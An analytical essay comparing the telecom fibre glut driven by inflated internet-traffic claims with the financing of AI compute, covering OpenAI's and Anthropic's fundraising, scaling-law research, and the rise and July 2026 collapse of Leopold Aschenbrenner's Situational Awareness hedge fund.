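By June 2001, companies had spent $35 billion in two years and laid 100 million miles of fibre around the world, but only 5% of it was active, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Dreazen cites a figure of 2.7% for the United States in 2002 from the research firm Telegeography.

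These percentages exaggerate the waste. Once a company has dug a trench, extra strands of glass are a cheap way to avoid digging again, and Metromedia generally installed 432 strands along each route. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001) reports that the consulting firm TeleChoice counted only fibre with transmitters attached and found that more than 63% of the routes between major US cities were at or near capacity. But owners could attach transmitters to the rest much faster than anyone could dig a new route, so this unlit fibre still held prices down. Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% in each of two consecutive years, to about an eighth of their starting level.

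Better equipment made the surplus much larger. Odlyzko estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, US long-distance companies increased their fibre mileage about fivefold, while demand on the whole long-distance network grew about fourfold. The extra fibre alone would have created a small surplus, but over the same four years engineers learned to send many colours of light down one strand, which multiplied each fibre's capacity by about 100. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold. If traffic had grown as fast as UUNET claimed, it would have filled that capacity in about two and a half years.

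Most of the long-distance data carriers went bankrupt, including Global Crossing, 360networks and eventually WorldCom. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost more than 95% of their value. By Cleland's count, 14 telecom companies were worth about $100 billion in 1996, $1.4 trillion in 2000 and less than $200 billion in early 2003. Much of that fall only erased gains that optimism had created. The consultant Mark Bruneau put the money spent on unneeded networks, a smaller sum, at $70 billion or more for 1997–2002, according to a Boston Globe article cited in Mondaq's *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake*.

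### The later use of the fibre

Defenders of the boom reply that people did eventually use the fibre. 360networks came out of bankruptcy, and a 2011 FCC notice described its backbone as covering 18,000 miles of routes. That October, Zayo Group (2011) announced it would buy the whole company for $345 million, or about $19,000 per mile of route. After the crash, Coffman and Odlyzko had predicted in *Growth of the Internet* that supply and demand might be roughly in balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling annually.

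This reply supports the builders' belief that the internet would one day need far more capacity. It also shows that the spending wasn't a total loss to society, since later owners bought working networks cheaply and without the old debts. Fibre is well suited to such reuse because the glass lasts for decades, unlike the chips that take up much of today's AI spending.

The later use of the fibre doesn't support the 100-day claim, because the investors' returns depended on when the traffic came. By the end of 2001, potential capacity had grown about 125 times as much as demand, so demand would have to double every year for seven years to catch up. In that time, a company that borrowed at Metromedia's 10% and added the unpaid interest to its debt would come to owe nearly twice what it had borrowed. The later use also doesn't show that building early was sensible, because fibres were carrying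 100 times as much as before and a company that waited could have laid fewer of them.

### Who could have exposed the claim

UUNET could have shown whether its claim was true by publishing how many bytes it carried each month. Other large carriers could tell the claim was wrong from the traffic they exchanged with UUNET and from what equipment suppliers told them about deliveries. Engineers who had been in the business since the early 1990s recalled "rolling our eyes" at UUNET's statements. The US Justice Department probably had the best statistics, from reviewing WorldCom's proposed merger with Sprint, but they were not public.

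The engineers' replies to Odlyzko partly explain the silence. Managers at Genuity, another backbone company, decided not to publicise the true rate because admitting to slower growth might suggest that Genuity was losing market share. Some engineers didn't want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. AT&T's internet access division was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year, and hadn't heard of Coffman and Odlyzko's research at the same company. Odlyzko met the division's staff at the end of 2000 and persuaded them to stop. Many of them were disappointed. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so its market share was rising, but the idea that they were falling behind had helped them get money from head office. According to Converge Digest, AT&T later accused WorldCom of causing the fibre glut with false traffic figures.

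An outsider could have used public information to find the problem. In an early 1998 interview, WorldCom's John Sidgmore said that internet revenue was doubling each year and that UUNET's bandwidth was growing tenfold. Coffman and Odlyzko noticed that these figures were hard to reconcile, since UUNET hadn't cut its prices by anything close to a factor of five. Doubling every three months from the end of 1994 would have multiplied traffic almost 17 million times by the end of 2000, enough for each of 500 million users to receive fairly good video around the clock. Most users were actually on slow modems for less than an hour a day.

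In 1998 an investor could reasonably have been unsure whether to believe UUNET's figure or an estimate that two employees of a competitor had put together from incomplete data. By late 2000 other consulting firms had also estimated much lower growth rates, but Crowe was still citing the old rate to analysts.

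## How OpenAI and Anthropic raised their first billions for compute

The first large investments in AI companies left many more records of what individual investors were thinking than the telecom boom did, because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, its leaders and its investor Microsoft. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and later fallen out with it. The case went to trial in April 2026, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the emails, texts and contracts made public. These documents are a partial selection. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. OpenAI answered that it had needed billions of dollars for compute, so it had a motive to publish the emails in which its founders predicted that need.

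### The founders' estimate of 2017

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. It aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, and compute did not at first seem to be the main obstacle. In February 2016 the co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, and that large clusters of machines were useful but less important. Altman later recalled a "religious" belief in scale, but his memory may oversimplify the history.

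Emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* show that Sutskever had changed his mind by June 2017. A big cluster had once let a laboratory run many experiments at once, but no single experiment could use all of it, so a university could still compete with Google. He changed his mind because engineers had learned to make hundreds of GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) work together on one experiment, which could now be 100 times larger and take about as long as before. OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, and the system played better as the team added machines. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months.

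On 12 July he wrote that AI breakthroughs had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments. Faster hardware would therefore let a laboratory discover more. He expected AI hardware to speed up tenfold each year for the next four to five years. He said OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, spending at most $12 million on equipment, and then increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware.

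The email went to Musk, OpenAI's main donor, and ended by asking how to find the money, so it was a pitch as well as a forecast. Its estimate of hardware progress was far too high. Nvidia's leading training chip went from about 125 trillion operations a second in 2017 to about 990 trillion in 2022, an eightfold gain, while Sutskever's rate implied at least 10,000-fold. The mistake made the project look cheap, because at that rate a flat budget would have bought ten times as much compute each year as the year before. Chips improved much more slowly, so OpenAI had to pay for most of the growth. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman puts computing costs at about $30 million in 2017 and an expected $50 billion in 2026. That means spending grows 2.3-fold a year for nine years. The 2026 figure alone is five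 times Sutskever's total, though some of it pays for serving customers.

The forecast affected the founders' plans. Musk told Brockman to do whatever was necessary about GPUs, and in the same conversation they discussed whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit. In August OpenAI's system beat leading players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step. According to the radio station AM 870 The Answer, Sutskever told the jury in 2026 that the win began the discussion of a for-profit company, because progress in AI required "a big computer". He and Brockman hoped to raise well over $100 million because they feared the data centre alone would cost that much.

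OpenAI's founders also had reasons besides compute to want a company. Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure in November 2015, before OpenAI launched, and again in December 2016, when he complained that a nonprofit lacked urgency. Brockman had a personal motive. Fortune (2026) quotes his diary from September 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

The negotiations then collapsed over how much control Musk would have. Musk had already approved withholding his usual quarterly donation of $5 million, so the talks initially reduced OpenAI's funding. Musk left in February 2018, predicting that OpenAI would fail because Google was so far ahead.

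Brockman was more hopeful. In January 2018 he told Musk that, in fundraising conversations, he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had a "very large appetite" for investing. This is the clearest evidence in the founders' correspondence that belief in a forecast could bring in capital. But the persuasive forecast was about when AGI would arrive, not how much computing would grow. The money would pay for compute, custom chips and more staff.

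### "AI and Compute"

In May 2018, while OpenAI was looking for its first outside investors, it published *AI and compute*, which estimated how fast the compute used in the largest training runs had grown since 2012. The paper covered a selection of well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough public information for an estimate. Where possible, the researchers counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips did useful work a third of the time.

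For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model at the start of the series, the two methods gave estimates of 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. The researchers aimed to be within a factor of two or three. That was accurate enough because AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind announced in 2017, had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. On the line of best fit, compute doubled every 3.4 months.

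OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959. Until about 2012, compute doubled roughly every two years, in step with Moore's law, and booms and slumps in AI funding had little effect on that rate. After 2012, growth came mainly from researchers learning to use more chips in parallel and "being willing to pay the economic cost", so investors' expectations could affect it much more than before.

A doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5-fold a year, which no budget could have sustained for long. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, and that the world's total hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. If the hardware for one run cost $5 million, at that growth rate a single run would need the whole trillion after five years. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the limit would come only about ten months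 later. A world budget ten times larger would alone delay it by eleven months. OpenAI said that cost would eventually constrain the trend and predicted only that growth might continue for several more years, but it also said "absolute limits remain far away".

In practice the trend broke almost at once. The essay *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* compared OpenAI's line with the largest models that followed, and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the line called for about ten. Growth later resumed at a slower pace. Data from 2012 to 2022 give a doubling time of 5.7 months, or 4.3-fold a year, which agrees with the four- to fivefold that MacKenzie cites from Epoch AI. The gap between the two rates becomes enormous over eight years, the time from OpenAI's post to 2026:

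| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 1.4-fold | 16-fold |
| 5.7 months (measured, 2012–2022) | 4.3-fold | 120,000-fold |
| 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 11.5-fold | 320 million-fold |

The stall is some evidence that the post had little effect on spending. If laboratories or their backers had treated the 3.4-month doubling time as a timetable, as chipmakers treated Moore's law, the largest runs should have kept growing right after the post was published. But it takes a year or more to turn money into working machines, so a modest effect could be hidden in the later growth.

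The post asked governments to fund more academic research and to prepare for safety problems and misuse, and it advertised jobs, but it wasn't aimed at investors. In the terms it offered investors that August, OpenAI didn't promise exponential returns but warned that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI.

### Microsoft's refusal and its first billion

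Microsoft had heard the argument for more compute two years before it invested. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, reports that in June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers to train the Dota system. After the system won in August, Altman wrote to Nadella that the next phase would bring major breakthroughs but need "huge amounts of compute". PC Gamer quotes his estimate of $300 million at list prices for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI could pay only part of that. Jason Zander, a senior Microsoft executive, liked the publicity but said the cost made the deal "a non-starter", and OpenAI took the work to Google.

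In January 2018 Microsoft's executives debated a larger partnership with OpenAI and were still reluctant. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough.

On 12 June 2019, Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, to explain what had changed his mind. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, with much of the text redacted. Scott begins by admitting that he had dismissed the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain (another Google laboratory) while they were competing at games. He took them more seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate".

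His example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Google had published the design, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train a copy because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months by then, which gave it a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models. Scott could already see the results. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had jumped by ten percentage points, and Gmail's auto-complete was becoming "scarily good". He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, the same day, saying it explained why he wanted the deal.

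Every number in the legible text of Scott's email describes something that had already happened. He gives no growth rate and no estimate of how much compute anyone would need in 2022. He argues that Google is ahead, but the email also depends on an extrapolation he doesn't argue for, that scale would keep mattering. If useful models had never grown beyond 340 million parameters, Microsoft could have repaired its infrastructure and caught up for much less than a billion dollars.

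In 2017 and 2018, OpenAI told Microsoft that more compute would bring breakthroughs, and Microsoft declined to pay. By 2019 OpenAI was making the same argument, but a competitor's lead was now visible in its products. OpenAI also offered better terms. In 2017 it had wanted a huge discount on cloud services, whereas in 2019 it offered a share of its profits, a commercial licence to its technology and exclusive use of Azure. Rivalry probably did more than extrapolation to change Microsoft's mind, though the better terms make it hard to tell how much rivalry contributed.

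That June, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the investment. In their memo, as GeekWire describes it, they warned that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. They also said Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what to build next. This comes closer to a compute forecast, since planning around the most demanding customer makes sense only if other customers will eventually want something similar. But they proposed bringing in such a customer and learning from it, which doesn't require estimating a growth rate.

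Nadella explained in a deposition that he and Scott thought OpenAI's research on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI. Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn much more from Azure than from its capped share of OpenAI's profits. When the companies announced the deal in July, Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would use Azure to train and run its software. Microsoft could therefore expect some of its investment to return as cloud revenue.

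### The scaling law came afterwards

Six months later, in January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the OpenAI paper that put numbers on what a bigger model would gain. They trained many language models on text from the web, from fewer than a thousand parameters up to 1.5 billion, and varied the amount of text and training. For each model they measured the loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next word or word fragment. When they divided the compute between model size and training in the most efficient way, the loss followed a power law:

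$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop/s-days. Multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Going from 1 petaflop/s-day to 10, for example, lowers the loss from about 2.66 to 2.37. This reduces the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of choosing among 14 equally likely continuations to choosing among 11. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

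Some of the trends in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" held across more than seven orders of magnitude, which is why the result impressed people despite the small exponent. A laboratory could measure a few cheap models and estimate how an expensive one would perform before paying for it. Altman's 2025 claim about "continuous and predictable gains" is a loose version of this. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also said that the curve must flatten eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly, and it did not estimate how much revenue a lower loss would bring.

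Microsoft can't have relied on this paper when it invested in July 2019. OpenAI could have shown it early results in private. Nadella's remark about the promise of language models would fit that, but he could equally have had in mind GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced that February. The money did help to test the power law. Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. In May 2020, OpenAI reported that the power law had continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. Microsoft's investment, made largely out of fear of Google, thus produced some of the best evidence that further investment would work.

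That evidence was public when Microsoft invested again, but the documents on the later rounds mostly give other reasons. In October 2020, Altman texted Musk that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars". Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on up to $2 billion more in March 2021. According to GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony, he wrote in April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest a further $10 billion, that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was recalling how IBM had let Microsoft, then a small software supplier, grow into a giant.

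Microsoft also wanted to see that OpenAI had customers. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, recorded that Altman had told staff the company needed $100 million in revenue to justify the next investment. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. When the $10 billion arrived in January 2023, ChatGPT had been out for less than two months and OpenAI was turning away users for lack of capacity. By then Microsoft did not need scaling laws to see that there was unmet demand for compute.

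### Anthropic's fundraising deck

Several of the researchers who had measured these trends, including Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei, left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Amodei had co-written both "AI and Compute" and the scaling-law paper. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained the deck Anthropic was showing investors. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which quotes TechCrunch's report, the company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available, and expected this to require spending $1 billion over the next 18 months.

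Anthropic estimated in the deck that the model would need about 10²⁵ operations of training compute, roughly 30 times as much as GPT-3. If OpenAI's 2018 trend had continued, someone would have trained a model that large by the middle of 2019. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released a few weeks before TechCrunch's report, took about twice as much compute as Anthropic's planned model. Anthropic was therefore asking for money to reach a scale that a competitor had probably already passed. Its compute plan was unlikely to be technically impossible, and investors could find it credible without believing in a long exponential trend.

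Performing 10²⁵ operations would take only a small part of the billion dollars. If Anthropic rented Nvidia's A100 chips at $2 an hour and ran them at 40% of their top speed, it would need about 22 million chip-hours, which would cost about $45 million. The rest of the budget would have to cover experiments, failed runs, staff, capacity for customers and other expenses.

The claim "ten times more capable" is even less precise. If Kaplan and McCandlish's law held, 30 times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss by about 16%. That might make a model far more useful, but the law predicts only the loss, so investors had to take the claim about capability on trust.

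Anthropic's most forceful argument was about timing. The company wrote in its deck that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This claim made waiting look dangerous, whereas an investor who believed only that AI would keep improving could wait a few years and buy into the winner. The claim could also help make itself true, in a way that a forecast of total compute could not, because investors who think latecomers can't catch up won't fund them, and the leaders will then be hard to catch. Musk had made a similar argument about OpenAI and Google in 2018, when he told Altman to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

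Anthropic closed a $450 million round in May 2023. Amazon committed up to $4 billion in September and Google up to $2 billion in October, which took the total past the deck's target. Amazon and Google also sold computing to Anthropic and competed with Microsoft, so each had Hood's reason to invest and a rival to keep up with, in addition to any reasons in the deck. The deck ties the request for money to a compute plan more directly than any Microsoft document does, but it doesn't show that the plan persuaded the investors.

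Microsoft's side of the 2019 deal is better documented, and it suggests that the deal did not depend on a published growth rate. If OpenAI had never published "AI and Compute", Microsoft would still have needed about six months to copy BERT, and Scott would still have been worried. Even if Gates had won the argument, Microsoft would have put money into its own models and machines to train them. OpenAI would have lost the most, because it had no other backer ready with a billion dollars and a cloud service. The founders' belief in scale therefore probably had more influence on which laboratory got the compute than on whether Microsoft bought it.

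## Situational Awareness, the essay and the hedge fund

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired two months earlier, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. It forecast the cost and power use of AI computing up to 2030. He was also setting up a hedge fund of the same name to invest based on those forecasts. A hedge fund is a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy people that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. The fund's investors were directly backing a published growth rate, which Microsoft had not relied on when it invested in OpenAI.

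### The forecasts

Aschenbrenner (2024) extended two trends. The compute used to train leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year, and better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given result at about the same rate. Over four years, each trend gives a factor of 100, and together they are equivalent to 10,000 times as much compute. He expected a further gain from "unhobbling", which meant turning chatbots into agents that can carry out whole tasks. In his view, OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4) in four years, and another jump of that size made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". His compute trend was fairly cautious, since Epoch AI estimates growth of four- to fivefold a year.

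He worked out the cost of this in a separate chapter of Situational Awareness, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. His first table covers the largest training cluster, the group of linked chips that trains a single model. He counted the chips in H100 equivalents, the H100 being Nvidia's leading chip at the time.

| Year | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Cost | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
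| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | A large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | Over 20% of US electricity production |

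At 2022 prices, the last cluster would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner assumed that a dollar would buy about 35% more compute each year, which lowers the cost to roughly $1 trillion.

The second table covers all AI investment worldwide. He expected it to double every year, more slowly than spending on the largest cluster, and to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. The power column compares world demand with American production, but only for scale.

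| Year | Annual investment | Chips shipped (H100 equivalents) | Power, as share of US electricity production | Share of TSMC's 2024 capacity for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | Tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | Many hundreds of millions | 100% | 400% |

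Aschenbrenner thought companies would keep ordering chips as long as the previous order paid off. OpenAI's revenue had recently doubled in six months, to $2 billion a year. He projected that if growth continued at that rate, a big technology company would have $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. He called the boom "investment-led" because companies must order chips long before the revenue arrives.

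Aschenbrenner didn't think he was starting this boom. Nvidia's data-centre sales had already risen from an annual rate of $14 billion to $90 billion within a year, and its competitor AMD had forecast a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027. He estimated that AMD's figure implied over $700 billion of total AI spending. Even without the essay, investors could have found a similar forecast from a chipmaker.

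At the end of the chapter, Aschenbrenner hinted that shares in Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC were still far too cheap. He predicted in a footnote that Nvidia's revenue would exceed $200 billion in 2025, while most analysts expected $120–130 billion. Nvidia's revenue passed $200 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026.

### A fund built on an essay

*Situational Awareness LP* (kiankyars, 2026), a reconstruction from public filings, dates the fund's legal entity to 6 May 2024, about a month before the essay. The essay was both a forecast and a pitch, and Aschenbrenner didn't hide its connection to the fund. That June, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) introduced him as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI.

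The first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Together they reportedly contributed $225 million (Son, 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*). Graham Duncan, an experienced hedge fund investor, also put in money. He told Goldman (2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*) that he had found the paper "provocative" and liked that insiders were building a fund around their own view.

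By March 2026 the main fund had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors, less than 0.5% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had spent on capital expenditure in 2025. The fund grew far beyond that amount mainly because its investments rose, by 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and by 439% in the first half of 2026.

US funds of this size must disclose their American shares and options every quarter. The filings that kiankyars collected show a bet on whatever might hold up the building of data centres:

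| End of | Disclosed holdings | Largest positions |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $0.25 billion | Marvell (chips), Vistra (electricity), Vertiv (cooling and power equipment) |
| June 2025 | $2.1 billion | Options against a basket of chip shares, options on Intel, Broadcom (chips) |
| December 2025 | $5.5 billion | CoreWeave (AI cloud), Bloom Energy (fuel cells), options on Intel |

Several smaller holdings were bitcoin miners. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) explains that such companies own large sites with plenty of electricity and can convert these sites to AI computing.

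The totals are only a rough measure of the fund's investments. The filings value an option at the full price of the shares it covers, though the option costs much less. Options made up 29% of the December 2025 figure. The filings also leave out private companies, short sales (sales of borrowed shares that a fund hopes to buy back for less) and many foreign shares, including those the fund came to own in SK Hynix, a South Korean memory-chip maker.

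### From buying a share to building a data centre

When the fund bought a CoreWeave share on the stock exchange, the money went to the seller, so CoreWeave got no money from the purchase to build with. The purchase could still lead to construction indirectly, through the share price, later sales of new shares, investments in private companies, or other investors it persuaded to buy.

A higher share price lets a company raise more money by selling the same number of new shares. For its New York listing in July 2026, SK Hynix planned to sell 177.9 million securities at $158.14 each, for $28.1 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *Korea-listed memory chip giant SK hynix sets terms* (2026). Three days later the price was $149, and the same number brought in $26.5 billion, so a 6% fall in the price reduced the amount raised by $1.6 billion.

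A fund can help companies finance construction by raising their share prices, but only if it is big enough to move them. Aschenbrenner's fund owned 9.4% of the data-centre company Core Scientific by October 2025, and buying a stake that size may well have raised the price. The fund would have had much more trouble moving the share price of SK Hynix, which was worth $1.1 trillion. Share prices also matter less to hyperscalers, which can pay for much of their construction from profits, than to small cloud companies that depend on new capital. Nobody has measured how much the fund's buying raised any company's share price during the boom.

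When a company issues new shares, it gets the money itself. *SK hynix prices US IPO at $149* (Renaissance Capital, 2026) lists the fund, Baillie Gifford and Coatue as three investors that had together indicated interest in $7 billion of the SK Hynix shares, or 26% of the sale. Their interest was not legally binding (fnnews, 2026), and how the $7 billion was divided among them isn't public. SK Hynix had earmarked the proceeds for new factories and lithography machines (Lee, 2026, *SK Hynix to list on Nasdaq next month*). This is the shortest documented route from the fund to physical equipment, but the factories probably didn't depend on it. Around midday on the first day of trading the securities were up about 16% (Morningstar, *SK Hynix stock surges in US IPO*), which suggests that other buyers were available. SK Hynix was also approaching 100 trillion won of net cash, or roughly $67 billion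 (Lee, 2026).

The fund's largest private investment was a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion in July 2026, though the fund probably paid much less for it. That money could have paid for compute if the fund bought the shares from Anthropic, but Anthropic received none of it if the sellers were employees or earlier investors.

There is better evidence that other investors followed the fund, but none of it shows how much money they moved. Son describes online followers who searched its filings for promising AI shares. *New Situational Awareness LP 13F filing* (2026), from the newsletter Situational Awareness LP 13F tracker, offered a calculator for approximating the portfolio within hours of a new filing. Professional investors also took notice. In January 2025, AI shares fell after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model. Duncan told Sharon Goldman that a major technology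 fund reportedly held on to its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." These investors were trackers in Palacio-Vera's sense, but they could see only part of the portfolio, up to 45 days late.

### The margin calls of July 2026

SK Hynix shares reached a record on 25 June 2026 and then fell, along with most of the AI supply chain. Investors had begun to doubt that the enormous spending on data centres would pay off, and borrowing was getting more expensive. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that some memory-chip shares were down 30% and that the semiconductor sector had its worst month since 2002. AI shares lost about $3 trillion, according to the headline of PULSE's *Citadel’s swoop on Situational Awareness helped stem a $3tn AI rout* (2026).

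The fund had reportedly borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own capital. Suppose a fund has $100 of capital and borrows $300 to own $400 of shares. A 25% fall in the share price would wipe out its capital. A 10% fall would cut the value of its shares to $360. It would still owe $300, so its capital would drop by 40% to $60, and its debt would rise from three times its capital to five. The bank then makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. To bring its debt back to three times its capital, the fund must sell $120 of shares, a third of what it has left. If those sales push prices down further, the bank makes another margin call.

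Banks had encouraged the borrowing. According to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*, some had offered to lend four to five times the fund's capital, although Barclays refused to deal with the fund because so much of its money was in one sector. Other traders then worked out which shares the fund owned and bet against them, expecting the fund to have to sell. The fame that had attracted followers to the fund also made it easy to attack. In a letter to investors reported by Sen and Saini (2026), Aschenbrenner compared the result to a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". The comparison with Merton's example is fair.

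By Wednesday 29 July Aschenbrenner was looking for buyers. Before the market opened on Thursday, Ken Griffin's investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares at more than 10% below their market price. The Financial Times put the shares at about $16 billion, according to 李's *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) specifies that Citadel took only the part of the portfolio that the fund had financed with loans. Aschenbrenner repaid the banks and kept the Anthropic stake.

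Shares the fund had owned rose that day. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, attributes the rally to the removal of a forced seller. This is the best evidence that the fund could move prices, and it comes from the week the fund was pushing them down. But $16 billion is about half a percent of the $3 trillion that AI shares had lost, so the fund is unlikely to have caused most of the fall. Its ownership may also have affected prices only briefly. Bawa (2026), in *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction"*, reports that Citadel got rid of more than 80% of the risk within three weeks, while the shares it was selling kept rising. If prices had depended on someone holding that portfolio, they should have fallen again as Citadel sold.

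The damage did reach another source of AI capital, Jane Street, a trading firm that had invested early in Anthropic and CoreWeave and also had money in the fund. It lost about $15 billion in July, partly because of its stake in the fund, and became more selective about risk (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). It had still earned over $40 billion from trading that year. In August the US Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed banks for information about the fund's trading (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026, *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*). The subpoenas don't imply that anyone broke the law.

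### How large the fund was and how much it lost

Published figures for the fund's size before the crash differ by a factor of two. Son gives a peak of $45 billion in assets in early July, falling to about $10 billion by the end of the month. Zuckerman and colleagues give "well over $20 billion" under management. The fund's reported returns help reconcile these figures. If the fund lost 67% in July and had $10 billion left, it must have started the month with about $30 billion of its investors' money, assuming nobody paid in or withdrew much. The other $15 billion of the $45 billion in assets would then have been bought with loans, and this amount is close to the value of the shares Citadel took over.

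On this reading, the higher figure counts everything the fund owned, and the lower one counts only what belonged to its investors. The loss was then about $20 billion. The $35 billion in the title of The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* is too high, because a fund that sells shares to repay a loan gets smaller without losing anyone's money. The reported leverage of three or four dollars per dollar of capital still doesn't fit, since loans of $15 billion on $30 billion of capital come to only 50 cents per dollar. That leverage may have applied to only part of the portfolio, or may have included derivatives, which let a fund gain or lose on a share it doesn't own. The lower figure for the fund's size may also be older, since the fund was growing quickly.

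Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports a loss of 65% after fees for the third quarter and a gain of 88.5% for the year to September. Together, these figures mean that $100 invested on 1 January grew to $539 by the end of June, then fell to $189 by the end of September. An investor who put in $100 at the end of June had $35 by the end of September.

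### The spending forecast held

Aschenbrenner's figure of $500 billion for AI investment in 2026 was too low. Goldman Sachs's estimate for the year is $765 billion, and by late October four companies alone had spent over $515 billion on capex of all kinds. His $1 trillion for 2027 is close to Wachter and Wachter's $1.09 trillion for five firms. Company totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leave out the smaller cloud companies.

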